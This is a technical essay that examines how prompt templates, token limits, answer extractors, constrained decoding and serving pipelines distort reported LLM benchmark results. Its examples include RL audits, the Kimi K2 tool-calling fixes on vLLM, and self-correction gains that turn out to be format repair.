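In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu audited seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models. They compared each paper's score for the untrained model with the figures in Qwen's own releases or in *A Sober Look*. Most of the papers reported untrained scores well below these figures, which left the size of the improvement unclear. In quite a few cases, the trained model was worse than the untrained one under proper evaluation. The auditors argue that much of the reported gain could have come without any training, from the correct prompt format, better answer extraction, the recommended sampling temperature, enough output tokens and worked examples.

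The token limit alone can make a large difference. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek trained to write long solutions, averaged 28.5% with a limit of 3,000 tokens and 54.7% with a limit of 8,000.

One of the seven papers, *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that carried little or no information about the right answer. The model improved on MATH500 by 21.4 points with random rewards and 24.6 with rewards for incorrect labels, compared with 28.8 with rewards for correct answers. The model's starting score was about 49%, close to the 50.6% that Liu and colleagues measured with the Qwen-Math template. The next table recalculates the gains from two higher starting scores, the 64.3% in *A Sober Look* and the 69.0% for the bare question.

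| Reward | Reported gain | Gain from 64.3% | Gain from 69.0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 | about 14 | about 9 |
| Incorrect labels | 24.6 | about 9 | about 5 |
| Random | 21.4 | about 6 | about 1 |
| Format only | 16.4 | about 1 | about −4 |

Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so their effect must come from making some existing behaviour more common. The same rewards often failed on Llama 3 and OLMo 2, which suggests that the effect depends on something particular to Qwen. When gains are measured from the highest starting score, random rewards add almost nothing, and even correct rewards add less than a third of the reported gain.

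Spurious Rewards later reported that a meaningless prompt could have a similar effect without training. Given a passage of typesetters' dummy text along with the question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 19.4% higher on MATH500 than with Qwen's default prompt, and higher than with any of the established prompts tested. If the 19.4% means percentage points, as in the training results, adding it to 50.6% gives 70%, about the same as for the bare question. The dummy text may therefore help mainly because it replaces a harmful template. In an earlier test, the sentence "Let's solve this using Python." raised the 7B model's score by 15.0% and the 1.5B model's by 24.2%.

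A critic of the audit objected that the 49% starting score was believable, because Qwen itself had reported only 55.4% for the base model on MATH with four worked examples. The critic also pointed out that the auditors had not tested the untrained and trained models under the same set-up. Better settings might have added 15 points to both, in which case the reported gains would stand.

The auditors replied that the 55.4% was for the full MATH dataset, not MATH500, and that two other papers had also measured about 64% on MATH500. They agreed that a common re-evaluation would be better, but said that, as far as they knew, the papers' trained models had not been released. Their main point was that if changing the inference settings can raise accuracy, higher accuracy after training doesn't establish better reasoning. The critic accepted this and took the milder view that the seven papers provide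 too little evidence for their conclusions.

That milder reading seems right, but the training runs of Liu and colleagues are evidence against the idea that better settings add the same amount before and after training. In the 1.5B model, the gap between the best and worst templates shrank from 25 points before training to almost nothing afterwards. This evidence is indirect, because they tested each trained model only under its own template.

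The same problem has since appeared outside reinforcement learning. A 2026 method trained a small "router" to skip or repeat some of a model's layers for each question, without changing the model's weights. Westerhoff and colleagues reproduced it and found that its gains came entirely from repairing the answer format. One fixed sequence of layers, used for every question, did better than the router. On Qwen3-32B with a better prompt, a fixed sequence gained 7 to 18 points at most difficulty levels because it made the model box an answer within the 50-token limit. With a 512-token limit, the ordinary model did better than the fixed sequence at every level.

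### Rewarding the format alone

On the Qwen maths model, a reward for format alone raised accuracy, presumably because the model had skills that it did not show under its starting prompt. A small 2026 experiment produced the opposite result. The experimenter trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a much smaller model, on 100 GSM8K problems and asked it to put each answer between tags. One run rewarded it only for using the tags.

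In 20 steps, compliance rose from 0.438 to 0.967 while accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.060. By the end of training, compliance had reached 1.000 and accuracy had fallen to 0.025. The test scored the last number in the reply, with or without tags, so missing tags can't explain the drop in accuracy. The model could earn the full reward with any number between the tags, and nothing in the training preserved its arithmetic.

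Two other runs show that accuracy and compliance can change independently. Rewarding correctness under a lenient extractor raised accuracy from 0.258 to 0.335 but reduced compliance from 0.390 to 0.062. A combined reward, with a weight of 0.7 on correctness and 0.3 on format, raised accuracy to 0.325 and compliance to 0.838. Each run used a single random seed, so the exact numbers may not repeat, but the fall in accuracy to 0.025 is large enough to show that a model can produce perfectly valid output while getting almost every answer wrong.

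### When the native template lowers the score

The Qwen results suggest using each model's native template, which often works for chat models. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) compared plain-text prompts with native chat templates in models that assess job applicants. The native templates raised validity from 0.622 to 0.781 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.321 to 0.551 for Llama 3.2 3B and from 0.287 to 0.576 for Gemma 2 2B. But they did not reliably make decisions more stable. The rate at which decisions flipped when the résumé's presentation changed fell for both Llama models but rose from 0.363 to 0.456 for Gemma.

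Westerhoff and colleagues found the opposite effect on accuracy. They tested six models on 200 maths questions each, using the same instruction and worked example with and without the model's native template. All six models were less accurate with the template. Qwen3-8B lost only 0.5 percentage points, but Llama 3.2 3B fell from 20.5% to 2.5% and Qwen3-32B from 40.0% to 1.0%.

The 50-token limit probably explains much of this. A chat template encourages a model to explain its work, and the limit cuts off the explanation before the boxed answer. When the researchers shortened the instruction and presented the worked example as an earlier exchange between user and assistant, Qwen3-32B scored 51.4% with its native chat template on the full 10,000 questions, compared with 34.8% for the best prompt without the template. Its scores with that template therefore ranged from 1.0% to 51.4%, depending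 on the rest of the prompt.

*The Powerless Noise* (2026), a study of how extra documents in the prompt affect question answering, reports a similar interaction. The chat template substantially lowered Llama 2's accuracy, and many of the failed replies broke off after openings such as "Here is the answer for doc". In another configuration, the template reversed the study's main trend: accuracy rose from 14.6% with no documents to 67.9% with 14 when the template was absent, but fell from 67.5% to 35.2% when it was used. Raising the token limit made the results much more stable, and Llama 3 then scored 77.7% with no documents and 80.8% with 14.

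A token limit may not explain every case. *CaLLM* (Celik, Vettoruzzo and Vanschoren, 2026) tested Gemma 3 with its native chat template and with the Alpaca template, an older plain-text format with headings for the instruction and response. On a collection of eight varied tasks, the native template averaged 0.21 and Alpaca 0.31, and the native template had its largest losses on tasks that require structured output. On 19 dialogue tasks, the averages were almost equal, at 0.35 and 0.34, but the native template scored 0.4 to 0.8 lower on some text-generation tasks and higher by about as much on classification. The metrics compare replies with reference answers, so a conversational reply may lose marks even when its content is right. The paper doesn't separate this effect from worse answers.

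These results support using the native template as a sensible default for a chat model, provided that the token limit and the extractor suit the replies it produces. The chat template supplied with a base model, however, may not match the text the model was trained on, as the Qwen maths models show.

### A mismatch introduced for safety

A mismatch can also be useful when training has taught the model something its developer doesn't want. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, studied chat models that become more willing to help with harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless data. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K under five templates and tested each version under all five. GPT-4 rated the replies to 400 harmful requests from 1 to 5, and the harmful share below is the share rated 5. "Safety prompt" means Meta's recommended system message,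 which asks the model to be helpful and safe.

| Fine-tuning prompt | Test prompt | GSM8K accuracy | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | Chat markers | 20.3% | 2.8% |
| Chat markers | Chat markers | 33.4% | 11.0% |
| Chat markers and safety prompt | Chat markers and safety prompt | 33.5% | 18.1% |
| Chat markers | Chat markers and safety prompt | 30.0% | 1.1% |

Fine-tuning with the safety prompt made the model less safe under that prompt than fine-tuning without it. Lyu and colleagues recommend leaving the safety prompt out of fine-tuning and adding it at test time. They argue that fine-tuning changes behaviour most under prompts like those in the training data, so a different prompt at test time preserves more of the earlier refusals. In this case, changing the prompt lowered accuracy by about 3.5 points. The method also reduced harmful replies in their tests of Mistral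 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The recommended combination uses Llama 2's chat markers in both fine-tuning and testing and changes only the system message, so this isn't a reason to abandon the native markers. Mismatches between other templates often made results worse. A version fine-tuned under the Alpaca template got 34.0% on GSM8K under the same template but 6.1% under a minimal plain-text one, below the original model's 15.3%. Moving from plain-text fine-tuning to the chat markers and safety prompt reduced harmful replies to below 0.5% but left accuracy at only about 24%.

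## Tool calls from Kimi K2 served with a faulty chat template

The researchers who tested the Qwen maths models chose each template themselves. In a deployed service, the program that runs the model applies the template, and users may not notice a fault because they still get fluent replies. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer describes such a case with Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In a standard test of tool calling, the model made 1,286 valid calls on Moonshot's own service but 218 when the engineer ran it on vLLM.

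### What the verifier sends and counts

Kimi K2 is an open-weight model, so any company can serve it, and Moonshot AI saw large differences in tool calling between the companies that did. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* measures these differences by sending the same 4,000 requests, half of which are public, to every provider. Each request is a conversation with definitions of the available tools, according to EvalScope's *k2 verifier*, which documents another version of the test.

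Every reply has a "finish reason", a label that records why generation ended. It is "tool_calls" if the server recognised a tool call and "stop" if the model just finished its reply. The verifier uses these labels to check whether a provider's model calls tools on the same requests as Moonshot's. If TP is the number of requests on which both made a call, FP the number on which only the provider did, and FN the number on which only Moonshot did, then

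precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The other main figure, schema accuracy, is the share of recognised calls that fit the tool's schema, a formal description of the fields and types it accepts. Despite its name, it measures validity rather than correctness, so a call for the weather in Boston would pass even if the user had asked about Berlin.

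F1 can't be expected to reach 100%, because the model samples its replies. When Moonshot tested its own service repeatedly with K2 0905, the version the engineer used, F1 averaged 84% and never fell below 82.71%. Moonshot therefore accepts any provider above 80%.

### Three faults in the pipeline

In the first run on vLLM, many requests that should have led to a tool call ended with "stop". The model was continuing the conversation as plain text instead of starting a reply. The engineer then built the prompts outside vLLM with the model's own template function and sent the text to a lower-level interface that applies no template. Most of the failures disappeared, so the fault had to be in the way vLLM called the template.

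K2's template adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn only when the caller sets the parameter `add_generation_prompt`. The template function accepted this parameter through a catch-all for extra arguments. For security reasons, vLLM passes only the arguments that a function names explicitly, so it dropped the parameter without reporting an error. The prompt then ended after the user's message, which is an input-side mismatch. Moonshot fixed it by naming the parameter in the function, and the engineer submitted a change to vLLM that lets standard template parameters through.

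The next fault affected conversations that already contained a tool call. When a model calls a tool without writing anything else, the content of its message is an empty string. vLLM converted that string into its internal format, a list with one empty text item. K2's template could handle only a string, so it printed the list into the prompt as code: `[{'type': 'text', 'text': ''}]`. On the next turn, this code appeared in the prompt as part of the model's earlier reply. Moonshot changed the template to handle both strings and lists.

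The last fault was in the parser. K2 writes a tool call as text, with markers between its parts. The table shows a call to a search tool as the model wrote it and in the form that vLLM's parser could read.

| Part of the call | Written by the model | Readable by the parser |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Markers that open the tool-call section and the call | The same |
| Identifier | search:2 | functions.search:2 |
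| Arguments | A marker, then the arguments | The same |

The parser found the tool's name by taking the text between the dot and the colon. Since "search:2" has no dot, the code raised an error and vLLM discarded the call, even though it contained the tool's name. The model had probably copied this form from earlier turns, which contained identifiers such as "search:0". Moonshot AI explains that its service had generated those identifiers. The service adds the missing prefix to every earlier call before passing the conversation to the model, so the identifiers are harmless there.

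Moonshot recommends that other providers rename the identifiers in the same way. It has since added the prefix to the earlier calls in its test requests. The engineer also proposed a more tolerant parser for vLLM.

### Before and after the fixes

| | Moonshot's service | vLLM, first run | vLLM, after the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised tool calls | 1,286 | 248 | 1,325 |
| Calls that fit the schema | 1,286 | 218 | 1,007 |
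| Schema accuracy | 100% | 88% | 76% |

The last column matches Moonshot's published results. The text of the engineer's account instead gives 971 valid calls and 316 errors, possibly from a separate run.

After the fixes, F1 was 83.57%, about the same as when Moonshot compared its own service with itself, so the model was again calling tools at the right times. Schema accuracy fell from 88% to 76% even though the number of valid calls more than quadrupled, because this metric leaves out calls the model failed to make. The completion rate didn't help find the fault either, since 3,997 of the 4,000 requests completed in both runs.

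The account gives no score after each fix, so we can't tell how much each one contributed, but the manual test suggests that the missing marker caused most of the damage.

Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the current request didn't offer, such as an image generator that appeared earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's service prevents these errors with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the model's tool calls to the available tools. vLLM had no equivalent at the time. Moonshot's 100% therefore reflects both the model and the Enforcer, so even a perfect template would not have guaranteed the same score on vLLM.

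### Results by provider

On 15 November 2025, Moonshot tested K2 0905 and K2 Thinking, a version that reasons before it replies. The table shows some of the results. SGLang, like vLLM, is an open-source program for serving models.

| Provider or program | K2 Thinking, tool calls | K2 Thinking, schema accuracy | K2 0905, tool calls | K2 0905, schema accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,958 | 100% | 1,274 | 100% |
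| Fireworks | 1,703 | 100% | 1,453 | 100% |
| SiliconFlow | 2,119 | 98.96% | 1,305 | 99.77% |
| SGLang | 1,874 | 95.52% | 1,269 | 73.13% |
| vLLM | 2,128 | 87.22% | 1,325 | 76.00% |
| DeepInfra | 2,071 | 86.91% | 1,365 | 100% |
| Together | 1,893 | 84.63% | 1,266 | 71.96% |
| Chutes | 3,657 | 83.05% | 1,271 | 96.70% |

A provider's result for one model is a poor guide to its result for another. DeepInfra had no invalid calls with K2 0905, but about one in eight of its calls was invalid with K2 Thinking. High schema accuracy also doesn't show that the model calls tools at the right times. Groq's 1,042 calls with K2 0905 were all valid, but its F1 was only 69.52%. With K2 Thinking, Chutes made nearly twice as many calls as Moonshot's own service, and its F1 was 68.10%, below Moonshot's 73% minimum for that model.

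These tests do not measure whether a provider's model gives correct answers. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a broader set of checks, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, released with Kimi K2.6 in 2026. It keeps the tool-call test and adds benchmarks for reading text in images, understanding images, competition maths and coding. Moonshot chose each benchmark to expose a particular kind of fault. For example, the maths problems need very long answers, which can reveal memory errors that short tests miss. Moonshot also publishes its own scores, such as 98.4% on the AIME 2025 maths competition, as a target for providers.

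Before running any of these benchmarks, the verifier checks that the provider enforces the correct settings. Moonshot had traced many reports of low scores to wrong sampling settings. Its own service now locks those settings for reasoning models and checks that users send the model's earlier reasoning back with each request.

### Errors that stay in the history

The malformed identifiers show how a history mismatch can sustain itself. A bad identifier in an early turn makes the model more likely to write another one. If a tolerant parser accepts the new call, the application runs it and adds it to the conversation, giving the model two bad examples to copy. A strict parser may keep the second example out of the history, but it loses the call. Providers therefore need to rename old identifiers even if their parser can read them. Neither vLLM nor Moonshot reports how often K2 copied a bad identifier,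 so it isn't clear how fast such errors spread. vLLM reports that malformed identifiers became much rarer once the first two faults were fixed.

Old turns can also cause parsing errors directly. Poolside found that one of vLLM's parsers searched the whole prompt for the marker that closes the model's reasoning. Poolside's Laguna models keep reasoning from earlier turns in the prompt, so the parser could match an old marker and treat the new reasoning as already finished. Poolside's replacement searches only the current turn.

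Poolside also checks for history mismatch during reinforcement learning. Its training system stores the exact tokens of each conversation, but the chat template used in production might format the same conversation slightly differently. After every generation step, the system renders the conversation with the production template and asserts that the result exactly matches the stored text.

The check covers slightly less than Poolside suggests when it says this removes the risk of a mismatch at deployment. For the comparison, a special setting makes the template insert the model's replies word for word, so the check covers the text around each reply but not whether the template can rebuild a reply from its parsed parts. If Moonshot had run such a check through vLLM, the check would have caught K2's missing opening marker but probably missed the stray code, which was inside a reply.

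### Removing earlier reasoning

Some applications delete a model's reasoning from earlier turns. MiniMax (2025), a Chinese developer, measured how this affects its M2 model, which alternates between reasoning and tool calls.

| Benchmark | Earlier reasoning kept | Earlier reasoning removed |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 69.4 | 67.2 |
| Tau² (tool use with a simulated user) | 87 | 64 |
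| BrowseComp (web research) | 44.0 | 31.4 |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 75.7 | 67.9 |
| xBench (a further agent benchmark) | 72.0 | 66.0 |

In *Aligning to What?*, MiniMax attributes much of the criticism of M2's performance to users who had accidentally discarded the model's reasoning. The company blames a widely used OpenAI programming interface that has no way to send the reasoning back. Anthropic's interface has one, but many applications don't use it.

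MiniMax doesn't say how many runs the scores come from, so the small difference on SWE-bench Verified may be noise. The larger losses are less likely to be noise, but they have two possible causes. Removing the model's earlier reasoning leaves it with a history unlike those it was trained on, and also removes plans and conclusions that it may not have written down anywhere else.

Other models can do well without their old reasoning. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, tested DeepSeek V4 Flash on 80 tasks in coding, office work, security and web use. When they deleted all past reasoning but kept the actions and their results, the average score rose from 62.67 to 71.78 and the model used 63% fewer tokens. Almost all the gain came from the security and web tasks, and the coding score hardly changed. Deleting a random 5% of the reasoning also raised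 the average by more than 5 points. This suggests the baseline run was unusually poor, or that scores on this set vary a lot between runs.

Some smaller experiments by Wang and colleagues are more informative because they start from a fixed point in a task. The model scored 0.872 with its full history and 0.675 without any past reasoning. But once the model had saved the relevant code to a file, deleting the later reasoning made no difference. Past reasoning seems to matter most when it is the only record of something the model has worked out. For a model designed to keep its reasoning, such as M2, sending all of it back is safer.

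### Blocking invalid tokens

Grammar-constrained decoding prevents invalid output instead of repairing it. At each step, a program works out which tokens could continue a valid output and gives all other tokens a probability of zero. It then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. If Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens before scaling, the new probability of an allowed token is

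P′(token | text so far) = P(token | text so far) / Z

For a whole answer of T tokens that fits the grammar, this gives

P′(answer) = P(answer) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Every Z is at most 1, so the probability of the answer can't fall. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) use this to prove that the method doesn't reduce accuracy if the right answer fits the grammar and if the prompt, the required format and the reasoning before the answer stay the same. They count a right answer in the wrong format as an error, as a strict pipeline would.

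The same scaling can also make valid but wrong answers more likely. In an invented example, a user asks for a half-hour meeting, and the duration must be a whole number of minutes. Out of 100 unconstrained replies, 54 contain "1/2 hour", 6 contain "15", 36 contain "30" and 4 contain "30 min". The grammar rejects the slash after the "1". If "5" is the only other likely continuation, the 54 "1/2 hour" replies become "15", bringing that wrong answer to 60 replies. The 4 "30 min" replies become "30", bringing the correct answer to 40.

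With the grammar, validity has risen from 42% to 100%, but accuracy has risen only from 36% to 40%. Of the 100 meetings, 60 now have the wrong length, compared with 6 before. Without the grammar, most of those 60 requests would have produced an error that the application could detect.

A grammar can also enforce the wrong format. If a user required K2 to call a tool, vLLM could apply a grammar for generic JSON calls. This created a mismatch in the output, because K2 uses its own markers and its parser looks for them. alexeldeib (2026), in *fix: route Kimi forced tools through native parser*, proposed a grammar built from K2's markers instead.

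The first draft of that grammar was too strict because it allowed no space before the marker that introduces the arguments. A reviewer noticed this and warned that a wrong grammar could make the model write text unlike its training data. When alexeldeib checked real output from K2.6, it did contain spaces around the markers. The grammar also has to allow reasoning before the tool call. If it applies from the first token and allows only a tool call, a reasoning model cannot reason before making the call.

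### What forcing a format costs

Recent studies disagree about whether constrained decoding lowers accuracy, largely because they compare different things. A fair test of the constraint keeps the prompt and required format the same. Nguyen and colleagues did this with open models of up to 32 billion parameters. In one task, a model reasoned freely about how to join the last letters of four names, and a second model then extracted the answer. Constraining only the extraction raised accuracy by 3 to 6 points, whichever of the six models had done the reasoning.

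Part of that gain came from extra information, because the grammar allowed only answers of exactly four letters. Such constraints helped more than ones that enforced only the format. Extracting an answer from finished reasoning can also serve as a control in tests of self-correction, since it can repair the answer's format without a new attempt at the question.

Asking for a structured format in the prompt can reduce accuracy more than enforcing it does. *The Format Tax* tested ten models and four formats and found that most of the accuracy loss came from the request. Adding examples or a description of the schema did not remove the loss, but letting the model reason before formatting its answer recovered most of it. Recent closed models lost almost no accuracy. The loss may not be general even among other models, since *Capacity, Not Format* cites a 2026 causal analysis that found no effect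 of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

Small models appear to be more vulnerable. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested three models with fewer than 2 billion parameters on simple tasks that required JSON answers. Enforcing the schema raised validity from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of right answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. The 19.7% includes right answers in invalid JSON. The share of answers that were both valid and right fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%. A pipeline that rejects invalid JSON would therefore lose few right answers, but its wrong answers would be harder to spot, because the share of outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%.

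Ray also tested a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 200 requests to schedule meetings. Every call was valid, but 91.5% were right when the prompt asked for JSON, compared with 48.0% when the schema was enforced. In one example, the user asked for 30 minutes and the model booked 180. Because such a call is valid, a parser would not reject it or trigger a retry.

The grammar alone probably didn't cause this drop. All 200 unconstrained calls already fitted the schema, so blocking only tokens that break it should have changed very little. All 104 failed calls had the wrong duration, which points to a specific fault in the set-up. The decoder may have enforced a field order or spacing that the schema check didn't require, or the prompts may have differed.

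For larger JSON outputs, a grammar may help with the structure but not the content. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) tested models on 100 tasks, each with its own schema. Every model did best with a grammar made from the task's schema, second best with a general JSON grammar, and worst with no grammar. But *STAGE* (2026), which tested the extraction of structured data from documents, found that a grammar raised Qwen3-4B's schema validity by 3 points and lowered the accuracy of the extracted values by 2 points. Training the model for the task, without a grammar, raised value accuracy by 22 points.

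When the researchers added a grammar to the trained model, even schema validity fell by 4 points. They concluded that the grammar had blocked correct tokens. Another possible cause is that the grammar software couldn't process every schema. In the tests of the untrained model, the software failed on 53 of 851 schemas, or about 6%.

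## Format repair that was counted as self-correction

A pipeline can ask a model to check its output instead of constraining it. In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that this tended to lower accuracy on reasoning tasks when the model had no outside information about its mistakes. Later studies found gains on some tasks. But accuracy can rise either because the second reply corrects the first or because it gives the same answer in a form the extractor can read. Chen, Qu and Wang measured these two effects separately in *The Calibration Floor* (2026) and found that, for models with 4 billion parameters or more, most of the large gains came from format repair.

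### Tasks where a second look helps or hurts

Huang and colleagues tested four models on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The table shows accuracy before revision and after one and two rounds.

| Model | GSM8K: before, round 1, round 2 | CommonsenseQA: before, round 1, round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9%, 75.1%, 74.7% | 75.8%, 38.1%, 41.8% |
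| GPT-4 | 95.5%, 91.5%, 89.0% | 82.0%, 79.5%, 80.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5%, 88.0%, 90.0% | 84.0%, 81.5%, 83.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.0%, 43.5%, 36.5% | 64.0%, 37.5%, 36.5% |

Earlier papers had reported gains on these tasks because they used the reference answer to decide when to stop revising. Under that rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. The rule protects every right answer from revision, which a deployed pipeline can't do.

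Huang and colleagues traced some of the gains to a fuller follow-up prompt. In one task, the model had to write sentences using all of 20 to 30 given concepts, and its coverage of them rose from 44.0% to 67.0% after revision. When they put the full requirement in the first prompt, coverage was 81.8% before revision and 75.1% after.

Revision also uses extra model calls that could go towards independent attempts. On GSM8K, three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated for two rounds produced nine responses and reached 83.0% accuracy. A majority vote over nine separate responses reached 88.2%.

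Stav and colleagues tested five newer models in 2026 and found that the effect of self-correction depends on the task. The largest gains were on SAT, where the model must find true or false values that satisfy a logical formula. Such values are hard to find but easy to check by substituting them into the formula. Accuracy rose from 34.6% to 65.0% for Mistral Large and from 97% to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro, and revision never turned more than 2.1% of a model's answers from right to wrong.

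Results were less consistent on BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. On its multiple-choice questions, two of the five models became slightly less accurate. Two language-model judges rated each BBEH task for how much reasoning it needed and how easily a model could verify an answer. The average gain had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the reasoning rating and 0.65 with the ease-of-verification rating.

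Some gains seem to come from a fresh attempt rather than from checking. On the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, DeepSeek V3.1's score rose from 13.5% to 20.0%. It kept only 5.0 of the original 13.5 points and gained 15.0 on questions it first got wrong. Changing answers often did little harm here because the model had few right answers to lose. But in Codenames, a word game, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889.

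### The net gain from revision

A pipeline can try to avoid harmful changes by revising only the answers in which the model has low confidence. Chen and colleagues call the rule that decides this a gate. They use the following quantities to describe the result:

- acc₀ is the accuracy of the first answers.
- TPR is the share of wrong first answers that the gate sends for revision.
- FPR is the share of right first answers that it sends for revision.
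- r is the share of revised wrong answers that become right.
- d is the share of revised right answers that become wrong.

Only revised items can change accuracy. The share of all items that go from wrong to right is (1 − acc₀) × TPR × r, because an item must start out wrong, pass the gate and then improve. By the same reasoning, the share that goes from right to wrong is acc₀ × FPR × d. Therefore

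net gain = (1 − acc₀) × TPR × r − acc₀ × FPR × d

If the pipeline revises every answer, the true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) are both 1. On Humanity's Last Exam, DeepSeek corrected about 17% of its wrong first answers (r) and made about 63% of its correct ones wrong (d), yet it gained 6.5 points because 86.5% of its first answers were wrong.

A more accurate model has more to lose. In one of the paper's illustrations, acc₀ is 70%, r is 40% and d is 90%. Revising everything then fixes 12% of all items and breaks 63%, a net loss of 51 points. Assuming that the gate doesn't alter r and d, it produces a gain only if

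TPR / FPR > acc₀ × d / [(1 − acc₀) × r]

The right-hand side is 5.25 in this illustration, so the gate must select wrong answers more than five times as readily as right ones. (The paper prints 2.10, which leaves out the division by r.)

### Splitting the change in accuracy

The formula treats an unreadable first answer as wrong. If the model reviews its work and restates the same answer in a readable form, the formula counts that as a repair and r goes up. Chen and colleagues therefore sort the items by whether each answer was readable before and after revision. The change in accuracy is then

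total = content margin + format recovery + format loss

The content margin is the share of all items that were readable both times and went from wrong to right, minus the share that were readable both times and went from right to wrong. Format recovery is the share of all items that went from unreadable to readable and right. Format loss is the negative of the share that went from right to unreadable. The format margin is the sum of recovery and loss. The content and format margins add up exactly to the total change in accuracy because each item belongs to only one group, and an item that is unreadable both times scores zero both times.

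In a hypothetical test with 200 items, 120 answers are right at first, 50 are readable but wrong, and 30 are unreadable. Revision makes 24 of the 30 unreadable answers readable, and 18 of these are right. It also makes 4 readable answers unreadable, including 3 that had been right. Among the answers that stay readable, it corrects 3 wrong ones and makes 4 right ones wrong.

| Readability before and after | Items | Right before | Right after | Change in accuracy |
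|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable, readable | 166 | 117 | 116 | −0.5 points |
| Unreadable, readable | 24 | 0 | 18 | +9.0 points |
| Readable, unreadable | 4 | 3 | 0 | −1.5 points |
| Unreadable, unreadable | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All items | 200 | 120 | 134 | +7.0 points |

Accuracy rises from 60% to 67%, although the model broke more readable answers than it fixed. It repaired 21 of the 80 answers scored as wrong (26%) and broke 7 of the 120 right ones, so the net-gain formula gives the same 7 points. Among items readable both times, the repair rate is only 3 in 49, or 6%.

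The content margin has its own selection problem, because which items stayed readable depends partly on the revision, so they aren't a fixed sample of the questions. The revision may also have truly changed some of the 30 first answers that the extractor couldn't read. Chen and colleagues' range for the true content effect would run from −2.0 to +8.5 points here. Even this range is too narrow, because a recovered answer that is wrong may have replaced a right one that the extractor missed. If every unreadable reply contained some answer, the true effect could be anywhere from −8 to +12 points.

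### The same models under two sets of prompts

The main experiments used Qwen3.5 models with 0.8, 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters and Gemma 4 with 12 billion. Each model answered a question and then reviewed its answer up to twice, stopping early if the answer stayed the same. The review prompt contained no information about whether the answer was right.

The first prompts caused many unreadable answers. They specified a last line of the form "#### <answer>", and models sometimes copied the placeholder. The review prompt also invited a complete new solution, so models often hit the token limit before the final line. The researchers then replaced the placeholder with a concrete example, asked for a brief review and raised the token limits. They kept the old results for eight model-task pairs.

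The table shows the changes in accuracy after revision, in percentage points. For the first prompts, the content margin is the total minus the format margin. Small discrepancies come from rounding.

| Model and task | First prompts: total | Format | Content | Repaired prompts: total | Format | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B, ARC | +0.7 | −3.7 | +4.4 | −4.0 | +0.7 | −4.7 |
| 0.8B, GSM8K | −9.0 | −10.3 | +1.3 | +1.0 | 0.0 | +1.0 |
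| 0.8B, MMLU | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.7 | +2.0 | +4.3 | −2.3 |
| 2B, ARC | −13.7 | −13.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 | +3.0 | −5.3 |
| 2B, GSM8K | −21.3 | −12.3 | −9.0 | −1.7 | +0.7 | −2.3 |
| 2B, MMLU | −5.3 | −5.7 | +0.4 | +8.0 | +10.3 | −2.3 |
| 4B, ARC | +8.0 | +5.8 | +2.2 | +3.0 | +2.8 | +0.3 |
| 4B, GSM8K | −6.8 | −6.5 | −0.3 | +1.0 | +1.3 | −0.3 |

Chen and colleagues present this as a change from apparent harm to apparent gain. Three model-benchmark pairs fit that description: the 0.8B and 4B models on GSM8K and the 2B model on MMLU. The 0.8B model went from a slight gain to a 4-point loss on ARC, and from no change to a 2-point gain on MMLU. The other three pairs kept their sign. The 2B model lost accuracy on ARC and GSM8K under both sets of prompts, though much less under the repaired ones, and the 4B model gained on ARC under both.

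The paper also states that in every row the format margin follows the total far more closely than the content margin does. However, the 0.8B model's loss on ARC under the repaired prompts comes entirely from content. For the 2B model on GSM8K, content accounts for 9 of the 21 points lost under the first prompts and all of the small loss under the repaired ones. In seven of the eight rows, all except the 0.8B model on ARC, the format margin still changed more between the two sets of prompts than the content margin did.

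These results don't isolate the effect of format, because the repaired prompts changed several things at once and may also have affected the reasoning. A narrower test kept the 4B model's first answers fixed and varied only the review prompt. On MMLU, a brief review produced a format margin of +10.5 points, and a review of at most two sentences produced +11.5. When the prompt asked the model to re-derive the result step by step, the format margin fell to −1.0, because revision recovered 4 points but lost 5 to new unreadable answers. The content margin stayed between −0.5 and 0 throughout. On GSM8K, only 3% of the first answers were unreadable, and the format margin stayed between 0 and +1.5.

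### Getting the answer from the original text

A model that had already worked out the answer but failed to state it properly shouldn't need a full review to recover it. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding "Therefore, my final answer is" to each unreadable first reply and letting the model write up to 32 more tokens. On GSM8K, the 4B model gave the right answer in 63.5% of these cases, compared with 19.2% after the full two-round revision. These were replies to the first prompts, so the full revision could run out of tokens again, whereas the continuation only had to state a result.

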